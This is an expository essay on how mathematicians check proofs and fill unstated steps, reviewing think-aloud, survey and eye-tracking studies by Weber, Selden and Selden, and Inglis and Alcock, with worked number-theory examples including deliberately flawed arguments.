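# How mathematicians check proofs and why they accept proofs with gaps

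## What checking a proof involves and why written proofs leave steps out

A proof establishes a theorem by deduction from definitions, axioms and results that mathematicians already accept. Checking examples cannot prove a claim about every whole number, because there are infinitely many cases and a person can only try some of them. Once somebody has proved a theorem, mathematicians treat it as settled and build on it without rechecking the proof. This only works if people can tell correct proofs from incorrect ones, and for most proofs the test is that another mathematician reads the text and finds it sound.

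In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, the mathematics educators Selden and Selden (2003) use the term "proof validation" for reading and thinking about an argument to decide whether it proves its theorem. They describe validation as often much longer and more complex than the written proof. A validator asks and answers questions, agrees to claims one at a time, recalls definitions and theorems, and builds sub-proofs, which are small proofs that justify a single line. Readers do some of this without being aware of it. They need to do this extra work because written proofs leave steps out.

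### A five-line argument

A student in a university course on writing proofs handed in the argument below on a take-home test. The theorem was that, for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. The notation 3|n means "3 divides n", that is, n is a multiple of 3.

1. Let n be an integer such that n² = 3x, where x is any integer.
2. Then 3|n².
3. Since n² = 3x, n·n = 3x.
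4. Thus, 3|n.
5. Therefore if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3.

Lines 2 and 3 only rewrite line 1, and line 5 repeats the theorem. Line 4 is the only step that needs a reason, and the student doesn't give one. The missing reason is the standard fact that if a prime divides a product of two whole numbers, it divides at least one of them. Three is prime and divides n·n, so it divides n.

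The argument depends on 3 being prime. If every 3 is replaced with 4, the five lines read just as well, but the conclusion is false, since 36 = 6·6 is a multiple of 4 but 6 is not. The student's text doesn't explain why the argument works for 3 but not for 4, so a reader who accepts line 4 has supplied the fact about primes.

That fact is the warrant for line 4. A warrant is the reason, often unstated, why one line of a proof follows from earlier lines. A gap is a place where the writer moves to a new line without giving the full warrant, and gap-filling is when the reader supplies what is missing. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, divide the reader's job at a gap into three parts: noticing that the line needs a warrant, working out which one the writer had in mind, and judging whether it is mathematically valid.

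A reader can repair the skipped step in line 4 by adding something true, but some faults can't be repaired that way. For the 2008 study *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber wrote a deliberately flawed argument that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k+1 (5, 13, 17 and so on). Suppose there are only finitely many. Multiply them all together and add 4 to get a number a, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The next step is the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. None of the primes on the list divides a, so there is a contradiction.

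The claim about prime factors is false. Nine leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. The argument can produce this counterexample itself, because if 5 were the only prime on the list, a would be 5 + 4 = 9. This is a misstated step, meaning one the writer has written down incorrectly. The theorem is true, so a reader cannot catch the error by doubting the conclusion.

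A misstated step can still be a true sentence, though. Another student, trying to prove the theorem about multiples of 3, supposed that n² is a multiple of 3 and wrote in the next line that n = 3m. That is true, but writing it there assumes the theorem being proved. The student then squared 3m and concluded that n² is a multiple of 3, which was the starting assumption. Selden and Selden classify this as a proof of the converse (if n is a multiple of 3, so is n²). This argument differs only slightly from the five-line one, since both students passed from n² to n without giving a reason, and the fact about primes would justify the step in either case. But a reader who supplied that fact for the second student would have finished the proof by line 2, making the rest of the text unnecessary.

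### Why published proofs are not formal derivations

Mathematicians could in principle eliminate gaps by writing every proof as a formal derivation, in which each step follows from axioms or earlier lines by a stated rule of logic. Software can check such derivations mechanically, and Selden and Selden noted in 2003 that people had already translated many proofs into a computer language called Mizar and verified them by machine. But mathematicians rarely write this way for each other. Weber points out in *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice* that few proofs in mathematical journals come close to this standard. Hardly anyone translates a published proof into a derivation afterwards.

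The obvious reason written proofs leave steps out is length. A formal derivation of the theorem about multiples of 3 would have to include a proof of the fact about primes, then a proof of whatever that rests on, and so on down to the axioms of arithmetic. A summary of research on teaching proof from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) cites an estimate by Renz that proving the Pythagorean theorem using only the axioms and rules of inference in Euclid's *Elements* would take more than 80 pages. It also reports the mathematician William Thurston's view that authors leave out routine calculations and logical manipulations on purpose, because proofs would otherwise be impossibly long.

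Readability is a separate reason to leave steps out, apart from saving space. Some philosophers and mathematicians, including Thurston, hold that formal derivations give human readers less understanding and conviction than ordinary proofs do. Inglis and Alcock see a trade-off in writing proofs for students. If a proof states too few warrants, readers may be unable to finish checking it, but if it states too many, they have nothing left to infer and probably engage less with the text. Inglis and Alcock add that detail that helps weaker students may hinder stronger ones.

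Written proofs also leave out what author and reader both already know. Weber quotes Thurston's recollection that he started graduate school at Berkeley without really understanding what a proof was. He gradually found that each field has theorems and techniques that everyone uses without proof, some of which have no known written source. He was suspicious at first, but when he asked about a particular idea, people could explain it or send him to someone who could. On this account, an omitted step is a kind of reference to a community's knowledge, and a reader outside that community may be unable to follow it up.

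How much an author may omit therefore depends on the audience. The MAA summary gives the example of a student who wants to use the fact that the derivative of x(1 + x) is 2x + 1. The teacher of a traditional first calculus course might expect a calculation, while some newer calculus courses would accept numerical approximations or a look at the graph. A course in real analysis would probably require an argument from the definition of a derivative, and nobody in an advanced graduate course would bother to explain it. Similarly, mathematicians use the fact about primes in line 4 of the five-line argument without comment, but a student who uses it in a course that has not yet proved it has assumed nearly everything that was at issue. Selden and Selden wrote that filling the gap would amount to proving the theorem, and judged that the argument was not a proof.

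### What counts as a proof

The disagreement about line 4 comes from different ideas of what a proof is, and Weber reviews three of them. For formalists, a proof is a sequence of statements that obeys explicit logical rules. In a looser version of this view, an argument is a proof if someone could rewrite it as a formal derivation without changing its substance. Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh consider a proof to be an argument that convinces a mathematician who knows the subject. For Nicolas Balacheff and Yuri Manin, an argument becomes a proof when a community accepts it as one.

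These views are compatible, and Weber does not ask his readers to choose between them, but they can lead to different judgments of the five-line argument. It is not a formal derivation, though it would convince any mathematician who remembers the fact about primes. Whether a class of beginners should accept it depends on what they have proved so far, which is largely why the mathematicians in Weber's study struggled with it. None of the three views explains how to check a proof. If a proof is an argument that someone could formalise, we still need to explain how mathematicians judge that this is possible when they almost never do it.

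Weber later proposed that no single definition of proof will work. In a talk on proof as a cluster concept, he listed several properties that a typical proof has together, including that it is convincing, that it is deductive, that the community has sanctioned it and that a reader can fill in every gap. He expects mathematicians to disagree about arguments that have only some of these properties. He also asked 108 mathematicians to imagine a respected colleague telling them that Smith had proved a conjecture in their field, and to estimate how likely it was that they could fill any gap in Smith's proof. The average answer was 78 per cent, and only 13 per cent of them were sure they could.

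### Reading to check and reading to understand

People often read proofs to understand them rather than to validate them. According to Inglis and Alcock, someone reading for understanding trusts the author or the publication enough to assume, at least at first, that the proof is correct, and tries to grasp how it works. Someone validating the proof makes no such assumption. All eight mathematicians Weber interviewed said they want more from a proof than a verdict on its correctness, and three said they often care less about validity than about the ideas. One of them called checking for validity "subordinate". Another said he does not read the proofs in journal papers if he is already convinced of the result.

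Understanding a proof and checking it overlap, since it is hard to check a step that one does not understand. But feeling that one understands a proof is poor evidence that one has checked it. In 1995, in *Unpacking the Logic of Statements*, the Seldens asked what a teacher could conclude when a calculus student claims to understand that a proof establishes its theorem. The student may have gone through the proof in detail, or may not know that there were questions to ask. In the Seldens' 2003 interviews, one student wrote that the proof of the converse was the easiest to understand of the four arguments in front of her, and she accepted it as a proof of the theorem.

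### How researchers study validation

Most of a validation happens silently, so researchers need a way to observe it. The oldest approach in this literature is to have participants think aloud as they read an argument and decide whether it is valid, and then to analyse the transcripts. Weber did this with his eight mathematicians. The transcripts show reasoning in detail, including examples that people tried and doubts that they dropped. But talking may change the thinking. It may use up attention that the task needs, or it may help, because people who explain a text to themselves as they read tend to learn more from it. Participants can also misreport their reasoning by leaving out steps they were not aware of or describing steps they did not take. Weber warned that his method could not capture subconscious reasoning, and that his participants spent at most twenty minutes on an argument,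 while a real validation might take weeks.

Eye tracking lets researchers study how people check proofs without asking them to talk. Inglis and Alcock used infrared cameras hidden in a screen to record where 12 research-active mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates looked as they judged six short arguments. Eyes take in text during pauses of roughly 150 to 500 milliseconds, then jump. Psychologists have good evidence that, in demanding tasks such as reading, people mostly attend to the spot they are looking at. The recordings are hard to fake and don't rely on introspection, but they show only where and when someone looked. If a mathematician looks back from line 4 to line 3, she may be looking for a warrant, or she may have lost her place. The recording also can't show whether she found what she wanted.

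Surveys and interviews are the cheapest method and reach the most people, but they record only what people say they do. An MAA page on research questions about validation notes that the fine details of one's own thinking are hard to notice or remember, and suggests having mathematicians validate a proof shortly before an interview. Even then, their reports may be inaccurate. After the eye-tracking session, one of Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians said that she typically scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not show this. Surveys can also fail to test checking at all. Weber told his 108 respondents to assume that every statement and calculation was correct. That makes sense for studying what kinds of reasoning they accept, but it leaves open whether they would have spotted a mistake.

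Selden and Selden combined thinking aloud with an interview in a study of eight undergraduates, the whole enrolment of a course that introduces students to proof. Each judged four student arguments for the theorem about multiples of 3, including the five-line argument. The researchers considered only one of the four a proof. On first reading the students got 15 of the 32 judgments right, or 46 per cent, which the researchers considered about as good as chance, and they were unsure in another nine cases. By the end of the interview they got 26 right, or 81 per cent. The later figure needs some care, because by then the interviewer no longer accepted "unsure" as an answer. She was also the students' own teacher, and her questions had kept them thinking. But she never told them which arguments were proofs, so much of the improvement seems to have come from the students reconsidering their judgments.

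The Seldens judged students' answers against their own analysis of each argument. They believed other mathematicians would agree with that analysis, writing that mathematicians show "remarkably uniform agreement" about which texts are proofs, at least for mathematics at this level and apart from modest concerns about style or completeness. They had not studied any mathematicians, and they listed whether this belief was accurate as a question for future research. Weber, and then Inglis and Alcock, investigated it by giving the same four arguments to professional mathematicians.

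## How mathematicians fill in missing steps as they read

The eight mathematicians in Weber's study were professors at a regional university in the southern United States. All were active researchers, in fields from topology to applied mathematics, and all had refereed papers for journals. Every argument Weber gave them came from number theory. None of them specialised in it, though the research of two algebraists and a combinatorialist involved some number theory.

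Weber met each of the eight alone. They first thought aloud while reading the four student arguments about multiples of 3, and six of them finished all four in under ten minutes. He then gave them up to four harder arguments, one at a time, and asked them to judge each as something a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. After 45 minutes he ended this stage and interviewed them. Two of the harder arguments were proofs from the *American Mathematical Monthly*, one about odd perfect numbers and one about when −3 is a square modulo a prime. A third, supplied by a colleague of Weber's, was a proof that 2ⁿ divides 3ⁿ − 1 only when n is 1, 2 or 4. The fourth was Weber's own flawed argument about primes of the form 4k+1. Five people had time only for the arguments about perfect numbers and 4k+1 primes, and only two looked at all four. Most of the evidence on how these readers dealt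 with difficult lines therefore comes from a few lines.

### Checking the structure

A reader needs to know the plan of a proof before judging its steps, because whether a line is legitimate depends on what the writer may assume at that point. Seven of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study worked out the plan first, mainly by looking at which assumptions the writer had made, and then went through the lines. The eighth went straight to the lines. When one student began by supposing that n is not a multiple of 3, Mathematician E remarked that this was a proof by contradiction and checked that the student had negated the conclusion correctly. Another proof began by taking n² to be odd, which the theorem does not assume. Mathematician C guessed that the student was splitting the proof into cases and looked down the page to make sure that the even case was there too.

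When Mathematician G reached the line in the proof of the converse where the student writes n = 3m, G immediately rejected the argument for assuming its conclusion. Strictly speaking, this was hasty because, as Selden and Selden point out, a misplaced assumption does no harm if the rest of the argument never relies on it. But all the participants reacted the same way to assumptions of this kind.

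Checking a proof's structure can catch errors that checking each line would miss. A reader who tested the student's line on n² = 9, 36 and 81 would find it true every time, and might never notice the assumption behind it.

### A proof with a gap at almost every line

The perfect-number proof is an example of the work readers do on individual lines. A number is perfect if its divisors, including the number itself, add up to twice the number. Six is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The theorem is that any odd perfect number must leave a remainder of 1 or 9 when divided by 12.

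The first half of the proof shows that no odd perfect number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and the second half uses the same method to show that none leaves remainder 5 when divided by 6. An odd number leaves remainder 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 when divided by 12. The first half eliminates 3, 7 and 11, and the second eliminates 5 and 11, so only 1 and 9 remain. Here is an outline of the first half, where n ≡ 3 (mod 4) means that n leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4.

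1. Suppose n ≡ 3 (mod 4).
2. Then n is not a perfect square.
3. So the sum of the divisors of n equals the sum of d + n/d over all divisors d smaller than √n.
4. Since d times n/d is n, one of d and n/d leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 and the other leaves remainder 3.
5. So 4 divides every d + n/d, and therefore divides the sum of the divisors of n.
6. But 4 does not divide 2n, so n is not perfect.

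For example, the divisors of 15 pair up as 1 + 15 and 3 + 5, which gives 16 + 8 = 24, a multiple of 4. Twice 15 is 30, which is not a multiple of 4, so 15 is not perfect.

In 2005 Keith Weber and Lara Alcock described how readers must notice, work out and judge warrants, the general principles that justify the steps in a proof. Line 1 needs no warrant, because a writer may suppose anything. For the other lines, the reader has to find the earlier statements the writer is using and the warrant that leads from them to the new line. Judging a warrant includes asking whether the proof's intended readers would accept it. *Using Moment-by-Moment Reading Protocols to Understand Students' Processes of Reading Mathematical Proof* (2021), a study of undergraduates, lists warranting as one of three reading behaviours in which experienced students differed from novices.

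Line 3 follows from line 2 and the unstated principle that divisors of n come in pairs, d and n/d, with one below √n and the other above it unless both equal √n, which happens only when n is a perfect square. Without line 2, line 3 could fail, as it does for 9. The divisors of 9 are 1, 3 and 9, which add up to 13, but the only divisor below √9 is 1, and 1 + 9 is 10. The sum misses 3 because 3 is paired with itself.

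### What the readers did with each line

Weber counted 225 occasions in the transcripts on which someone read a line that could be right or wrong. He left out lines that only stated an assumption or introduced a variable. A line counts once for each person who read it, so the total covers far fewer than 225 different lines.

On 122 of these occasions, more than half, the reader accepted the line at once and made no comment. The transcripts can't show whether the reader instantly recalled a warrant or never noticed that one was missing. On 20 occasions the reader rejected the line, and on six the reader could not decide. On the other 77, about a third of the total, the reader hesitated, found some reason and then accepted the line. All but six of these 77 came from the harder arguments.

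Weber sorted the 77 by the kind of reason the reader gave, building up his categories from the transcripts as he went.

| What the reader did before accepting the line | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Built a sub-proof | 15 |
| Gave an informal reason, without working out the details | 33 |
| Saw from one example why the line holds in general | 7 |
| Looked for a counterexample and found none | 6 |
| Noticed a pattern across several examples | 4 |
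| Tested a single example | 2 |
| Something else | 10 |

Mathematician A built a sub-proof for line 2 of the perfect-number proof. Since n is odd, he only had to show that the square of an odd number never leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. He wrote an odd number as 2k + 1 and squared it:

(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4(k² + k) + 1

An odd square is always one more than a multiple of 4, so it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Weber called this a sub-proof because it could go into the written proof with small changes to the wording.

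At line 4 of the same proof, Mathematician A did much less. He asked himself how two numbers could multiply to give 3 in arithmetic with remainders on division by 4, and moved on. He seems to have seen that only 1 and 3 would do, but he did not go through the possibilities, which are quick to check. If either number is even, so is the product, which rules out 3. Among the odd possibilities, 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 both leave remainder 1, and 1 × 3 leaves remainder 3. Weber classed Mathematician A's reasoning as an informal reason because it contains the idea of a proof but not the details.

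Informal reasons were more than twice as common as sub-proofs. Mathematician B gave another one for line 4 of the five-line argument. B said that there is a 3 on one side of n·n = 3x, so there must be a 3 on the other, and because 3 is prime it must be in one of the two factors. A full proof could start from there, perhaps by comparing the prime factors of both sides, but B didn't write one. These readers mostly stopped once they could see why a line was true. Mathematician A's two responses show that the same reader could work out one line in full and only glance at the next.

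### Accepting a line because examples work

On 19 of the 77 occasions, the reader accepted a general claim after looking only at examples. Mathematician H did this with the line about perfect squares. He squared 5, 6, 7 and 8 and got 25, 36, 49 and 64, which leave remainders 1, 0, 1 and 0 when divided by 4. He guessed that a perfect square always leaves remainder 0 or 1, tried 24 squared, found remainder 0, and accepted that n could not be a square.

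His first four calculations amount to a proof once we add two facts. The remainder of a square on division by 4 depends only on the remainder of the number being squared, and any four consecutive numbers cover all four possible remainders. Nothing in the transcript shows that he had these facts in mind, though, and he went on to test 24 as if he needed more evidence.

Mathematician D did not understand line 3, about the sum of the divisors, and tried it on n = 8. The divisors of 8 add up to 15. Two of them, 1 and 2, are smaller than √8, and the pairs 1 + 8 and 2 + 4 also add up to 15. D then saw that the two sums had to agree because each divisor below the square root pairs with one above it, and the two multiply to give 8. This is a generic proof, an argument about one example that uses nothing special to that example.

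Weber noticed that 8 does not satisfy the proof's assumption, since it leaves remainder 0 on division by 4, not 3. This makes no difference here because line 3 needs only that n is not a perfect square, and 8 isn't one. But if D had tried 9, which also breaks the assumption, the two sums would have disagreed, and D could have wrongly concluded that the line was false.

On six occasions the reader tried to disprove a claim and failed. The proof about 2ⁿ and 3ⁿ − 1 relies on the fact that every positive whole number is a power of 2 times an odd number, with 1 counting as a power of 2. Mathematician E checked 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 3 and 5, then 6, and decided that the claim sounded reasonable. He said afterwards that he had started with powers of 2 because the claim was about them. When he noticed that the other numbers he was trying were all odd, he turned to even numbers that are not powers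 of 2. He mistakenly gave 6 as "2 cubed times 3", which is 24, but this didn't affect his decision. The claim has a very short proof, which is to keep halving the number until it becomes odd.

In two cases, a reader accepted a general claim after checking one example. Another line in the same proof relies on 3ᵃ + 1 leaving remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. Mathematician E checked that 3² + 1 = 10 leaves remainder 2 and carried on. The example may only have confirmed what he already believed, as Weber suggests can happen in such cases. The missing proof again takes one step. Every even power of 3 is a power of 9, and since 9 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, so does every power of 9.

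In all these cases the lines were true, but the same habits could let a false line through. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, distinguish four kinds of argument that a reader may bring to a proof: checking examples, consulting a mental picture of the objects, trusting an authority and deducing the claim from what people already accept. They note that a claim may hold for every example a reader tries and fail for another. The 4k+1 primes argument contains such a claim, that every number of the form 4k+1 has a prime factor of that form. It holds for 5, 13, 17, 25 and 29 but fails for others, including 9 and 21, so a reader who tried only the first five would not notice the error. All eight mathematicians rejected this argument, so at least here the habit of relying on examples did not mislead them.

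Weber concluded that the readers used their understanding of number theory to decide when to try examples and which ones to try. Mathematician H said that he wouldn't normally use examples to check a proof, but that they are easier to use in number theory, where one can show that a claim is true for some numbers and then argue by induction for the rest. In topology, he said, "you don't quite have that". Another interview answer suggests that familiarity with the subject also matters. A participant said he could rely on his intuition when reading proofs in analysis, but had to check every step logically in a field he did not understand, such as number theory. The proofs in which readers relied on examples were also in number theory, and a specialist might have needed fewer examples because more of the missing facts would have been familiar. The share of lines that readers accept from examples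 could easily differ in other subjects, but we can't tell by how much from eight people reading number theory.

### When the reader's reason is not the author's

The perfect-number proof gives no reason for line 2. Mathematician A accepted the line because of a piece of algebra, and Mathematician H because of a pattern in a handful of squares. The author may have had either reason in mind, or another one, and neither reader tried to find out. Inglis and Alcock point out that in Weber's results, readers sometimes seem to accept any warrant that convinces them of the next line, without working out which one the writer intended.

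This can conceal a mistake. Suppose a student believes that odd numbers are never perfect squares, which is false because 9 is both. Since n is odd in this proof, the student would write the same line 2, "n is not a perfect square." A reader like Mathematician A would supply the algebra, find that the line is true and approve it without establishing that the student had a good reason for writing it.

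Inglis and Alcock suggest that a reader can use a substitute warrant only for a step they already believe is valid, not for one they want to reject. To reject a proof because its unstated warrant is wrong, a reader has to know what that warrant was. A reader who guesses wrongly is objecting to an argument the author never made. A bad warrant also doesn't show that the line is false, since there may be a good one that the reader hasn't thought of.

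Readers also sometimes find no warrant at all. Four of the eight got stuck on a line of the perfect-number proof and could not decide whether it was justified, although the *Monthly* had published the proof. One called the proof "probably valid" and wanted more time, and the other three gave no verdict. They had reason to be patient, because Weber had presented the argument as a mathematician's work rather than a student's, and some of them said in the interviews that they try harder to justify an odd-looking step when a mathematician wrote it.

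### Why examples were enough

Philosophers have expected proof checking to be more strictly deductive. Imre Lakatos argued that if a proof is a formal object, finding one may take pictures, examples and intuition, but checking one should be largely formal. Rav (1999), in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, rejected the formalist thesis that every ordinary proof can be turned into a derivation in a formal system, and held that mathematical knowledge lies in ordinary proofs. Yet, as Inglis and Alcock describe his view, a mathematician who cannot see at once why a step follows will build a deductive sub-proof, splitting the step into smaller ones.

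How well Rav's account fits Weber's results depends on what counts as deductive. Only 15 of the 77 acceptances involved a sub-proof with the details worked out, so if only those count, Rav is wrong most of the time. But an informal reason such as Mathematician A's remark about remainders can be seen as a sub-proof with the easy parts left unsaid. Weber describes this kind of reasoning as informal but deductive, while Inglis and Alcock call it nondeductive. If these incomplete sub-proofs count, and the generic proofs do too, 55 of the 77 cases fit Rav's account reasonably well. Twelve acceptances clearly don't fit, because they were based on a pattern, a failed search for a counterexample or a single test. The remaining ten fell outside Weber's categories, so they aren't evidence for or against it.

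These readers accepted steps inside a proof because a few examples worked or because nobody had found an exception, though no mathematician would accept a new theorem on that basis. Weber offers two possible reasons for the difference.

The first explanation is that the reader could see how to prove the step without writing the proof out. Manya Raman, who interviewed mathematicians about informal and rigorous reasoning, argued that an informal argument fully convinces some of them once they see how to make it formal. A treatise quoted in Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (2019) makes a similar point about whole proofs. A mathematician is usually content to stop where experience suggests that translation into formal language "would be no more than an exercise of patience". This explanation suits generic proofs such as Mathematician D's calculation with 8, where the example itself showed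 why the claim holds. Weber found it harder to apply to patterns. The claims about squares and powers of 3 were each only a step or so from a proof, so the readers may have sensed that a proof would be easy, but that is a guess.

Weber also suggested that the readers wanted only enough confidence in a line to go on reading, not certainty. Weber thought this explanation especially plausible for the two cases in which a reader tested just one number. In a separate study, Matthew Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Adrian Simpson watched mathematicians try to decide whether statements in number theory were true. The mathematicians used examples to become highly confident of a statement but did not treat the examples as conclusive.

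Researchers disagree about whether mathematicians need certainty at all. Guershon Harel and Larry Sowder hold that a claim remains a conjecture for a person until that person is absolutely certain of it, and that mathematicians get their certainty from deduction. Weber and Mejia-Ramos counter with Michael Otte's argument that a proof cannot give absolute certainty even in theory, because the reader would have to check the proof, then check the checking, and so on without end. Otte's argument applies to deduction as much as to examples, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good. It does mean that readers always stop short of complete certainty, so the practical question is how far short they stop.

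How much a verdict loses when readers leave out the proof of a line depends on which of Weber's explanations is right. If readers accept a line because they can see a proof of it, they can produce that proof if challenged, and leaving it out makes their verdict little less reliable. If they accept lines because the lines are very likely true, small doubts add up. If a reader is 99 per cent sure of each of 20 lines, and the chances of error are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is only about 82 per cent. Twelve acceptances of this kind in 225 readings would add little doubt, but they would add more if some of the 122 silent acceptances rested on the same sort of confidence.

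Weber did not ask his participants whether they were certain of the lines they accepted, so his data don't show which of the two explanations is right. He could have tested this simply by asking each reader to write out the missing proof. The time limit makes it even harder to tell, because a reader in a hurry may accept a line provisionally and plan to check it later.

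## What mathematicians say they do and what their eye movements show

Weber also asked his eight mathematicians how they usually check proofs, and several said they first read the argument through for an overview. One said he reads straight through a proof "to get the flow of it" and then goes back for the details. Inglis and Alcock report that, according to Weber, the transcripts contain no example of anyone doing this. Most of the eight did work out the plan of each argument before checking its steps, but mainly by looking at what the writer had assumed.

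People may describe their own reading wrongly, or they may read differently when a researcher is listening and the argument is only five lines long. Researchers have tried to find out which by questioning more mathematicians and recording eye movements.

### What nine mathematicians said about reading proofs

Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine tenured professors at a large research university in the north-eastern United States for one to two hours each. The professors worked in fields including analysis, algebra and differential equations, and were more experienced and better known than the eight mathematicians in Weber's earlier study. The interviewers mainly asked what they hope to gain from reading other people's published proofs, what it means to understand a proof, and whether examples ever make them more confident that a proof is correct.

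All nine mathematicians said they look for ideas to use in their own research. M5 described a group of approximation problems that nobody could solve until somebody noticed that a particular differential equation gave the necessary bounds. The theorem mattered to him mostly because the same idea then worked on other problems.

Six of the nine mathematicians said they sometimes check that a published proof is correct, though Weber and Mejia-Ramos suspected that some of them were thinking of refereeing. M8 said he does not: "If it's in a journal, I assume it is." M6 had found mistakes in the literature but still starts by assuming that a published proof is right. M4 said that if he couldn't follow a proof, he would be "psychologically disabled" from using the result, even if somebody he respected immensely believed it.

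All nine said emphatically that examples raise their confidence in a proof. M4 sometimes keeps notes in two columns, one following the general proof and the other applying the same technique to a special case. Weber similarly saw Mathematician D work through a line with the number 8. None of the nine said they accept a line only because it holds for an example, but readers in Weber's study twice accepted a general claim after testing a single number.

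### Trusting, zooming in and zooming out

Weber and Mejia-Ramos drew on these interviews, Weber's earlier study and the writings of philosophers and mathematicians to propose that mathematicians read proofs in three ways, and may switch between them within one proof.

A reader can accept a proof on authority, because competent people have already checked it. Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite a mathematician who thought that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, "must be right". He reasoned that the experts would have found a mistake by then and that Perelman's earlier work had been reliable.

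A reader can also zoom in, which means checking a proof line by line and filling the gaps between lines.

Zooming out means grouping long strings of steps into a few main moves and asking whether those moves would establish the theorem. In the perfect-number proof, a reader zooming out would ask whether pairing up the divisors of n could work, and might see immediately that it would fail if a divisor had no partner. They would check later how the writer shows that n is not a perfect square.

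M5 said he looks for the big idea of a proof, and if it works he expects the remaining details to work too. He doesn't always check every step, even as a referee, because he doesn't have time. William Thurston said he read in a similar way in fields he knew well. He would look over several paragraphs of equations, recognise the idea behind them, and feel that he could write out the details himself more easily than decipher the author's version.

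Weber and Mejia-Ramos gave another argument that mathematicians zoom out. Some mathematicians and educators have estimated that half of all published proofs contain logical errors, yet most published theorems are true. This would make sense if mathematicians judge the overall argument well and the details less well. But Michael de Villiers holds that mathematicians are usually convinced of a theorem before they try to prove it, a view that Weber and Mejia-Ramos's paper mentions in a different context. In that case, most published theorems would be true however carefully anyone read the proofs. Weber and Mejia-Ramos presented zooming out as a conjecture. They said it is hard to explain how anyone does it, and asked other researchers to test their account with methods that don't depend on self-reports.

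### A survey of 118 mathematicians

Weber and Mejia-Ramos first tested their account with an online survey of mathematicians in leading American departments, and 118 replied. The respondents largely agreed with the interviewees. They said they commonly read published proofs for insight rather than to check them. They also said they consider the reputation of the author and the journal, work out how certain steps apply to examples, and concentrate on the main ideas and methods.

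Inglis and Alcock (2018) report in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* that 92 per cent of respondents agreed that it is "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal for the main ideas before reading it line by line.

The survey also asked about refereeing. Large majorities said that they skim papers they referee and that they check them for validity. Weber and Mejia-Ramos compared these answers with those about reading a colleague's published proof and concluded that the two activities are substantially different. This fits the interviews, where M8 said he did not check published proofs because he assumed that somebody already had.

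The researchers built the survey from the interview answers, so it could show that many mathematicians recognise those descriptions, but not that the descriptions are accurate. Dreher and Heinze (2018) considered existing studies of how mathematicians come to accept theorems and proofs mostly exploratory, with rather small samples, and ran their own online survey.

### Recording where readers look

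Inglis and Alcock used an eye tracker to test some of these descriptions. Their participants were 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates from Loughborough University in England. The undergraduates had done well in mathematics at school and had taken two semesters of proof-based calculus and linear algebra.

Each person sat alone in a quiet room and read from a screen, with no time limit. They read the four student arguments about multiples of 3, then two newspaper passages as a break, then two arguments that Inglis and Alcock described as submissions to a popular mathematics journal. One was Weber's flawed argument about primes of the form 4k+1. The other was about the integral of 1/x. The usual rule for integrating a power of x would require dividing by zero in this case, so the writer used the rule for nearby powers and took a limit, which gives the logarithm. After each argument,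 readers chose "valid" or "invalid" and rated how certain they were. They could talk if they wanted to, but most stayed silent.

The two groups took about the same total time, but they spent it differently.

| Averages in the 2012 experiment | Mathematicians | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on formulae | 45% | 55% |
| Length of each pause on a formula | 343 ms | 433 ms |
| Eye movements from one line to another, per argument | 78.8 | 53.3 |
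| Share of reading time before first looking at the last line | 50% | 66% |
| Extra back-and-forth sequences where a line needed a warrant (4k+1 argument only) | 14.9 | 5.0 |

The longer pauses suggest that the undergraduates found the formulae harder to take in. This doesn't explain the whole difference, since both groups spent about six minutes in total on formulae. The mathematicians spent longer on the words, roughly seven minutes against five, calculated from the percentages. Words such as "suppose", "thus" and "for all" express most of the logic of a written proof, so Inglis and Alcock suggested that the students were studying the reasoning less. Selden and Selden had suspected this from their interviews, in which students seemed to concentrate on notation and calculation.

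The mathematicians also moved between lines almost 50 per cent more often than the students. Nearly all the extra movements were between neighbouring lines, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they jumped two or more lines. This pattern looks like zooming in. Someone zooming out should look back and forth between distant parts of the text to see how they fit together, and Inglis and Alcock found no sign that either group did this.

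### Whether looking back means looking for a reason

A reader who can't see why a line is true will often need something from the lines above. Inglis and Alcock therefore looked for eye movements from a line to the one before it and back, which they interpreted as probable attempts to find the warrant that connects the two lines.

They tested this interpretation on the 4k+1 argument by sorting its steps into those that need a warrant and those that don't. The argument begins by supposing that there are finitely many primes of this form. The next step, that they can be listed, needs a warrant, though a very easy one, namely that anyone can list finitely many things. The line after that defines the number a, which needs no warrant because a writer may introduce a definition anywhere. If mathematicians look back to find warrants, they should do so more at the steps that need them, and this difference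 should be larger for them than for students. The mathematicians made on average 14.9 more back-and-forth sequences at steps needing a warrant than at the other steps, while the students made 5.0 more. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because six steps needed a warrant and only two did not, and the figures appear to be total counts. A reader who looked back three times at every step would make 18 sequences at the steps that needed a warrant and six at the steps that did not, a difference of 12. A reader who looked back once at every step would have a difference of only four. Since the mathematicians moved between neighbouring lines more often in general, they would probably have had the larger difference even if they paid no special attention to the steps that needed a warrant. A count per step would have been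 a fairer test.

Other evidence makes the interpretation more plausible. In Weber's transcripts, readers who hesitated at a line looked for reasons. Alcock and her colleagues later trained students to explain each proof to themselves as they read it (*Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*). In *How do people read mathematics?*, an article for Oxford University Press, Alcock writes that the training made students read more like mathematicians and improved their understanding of proofs. If searching for reasons makes students read more like mathematicians, then mathematicians are probably searching for reasons too.

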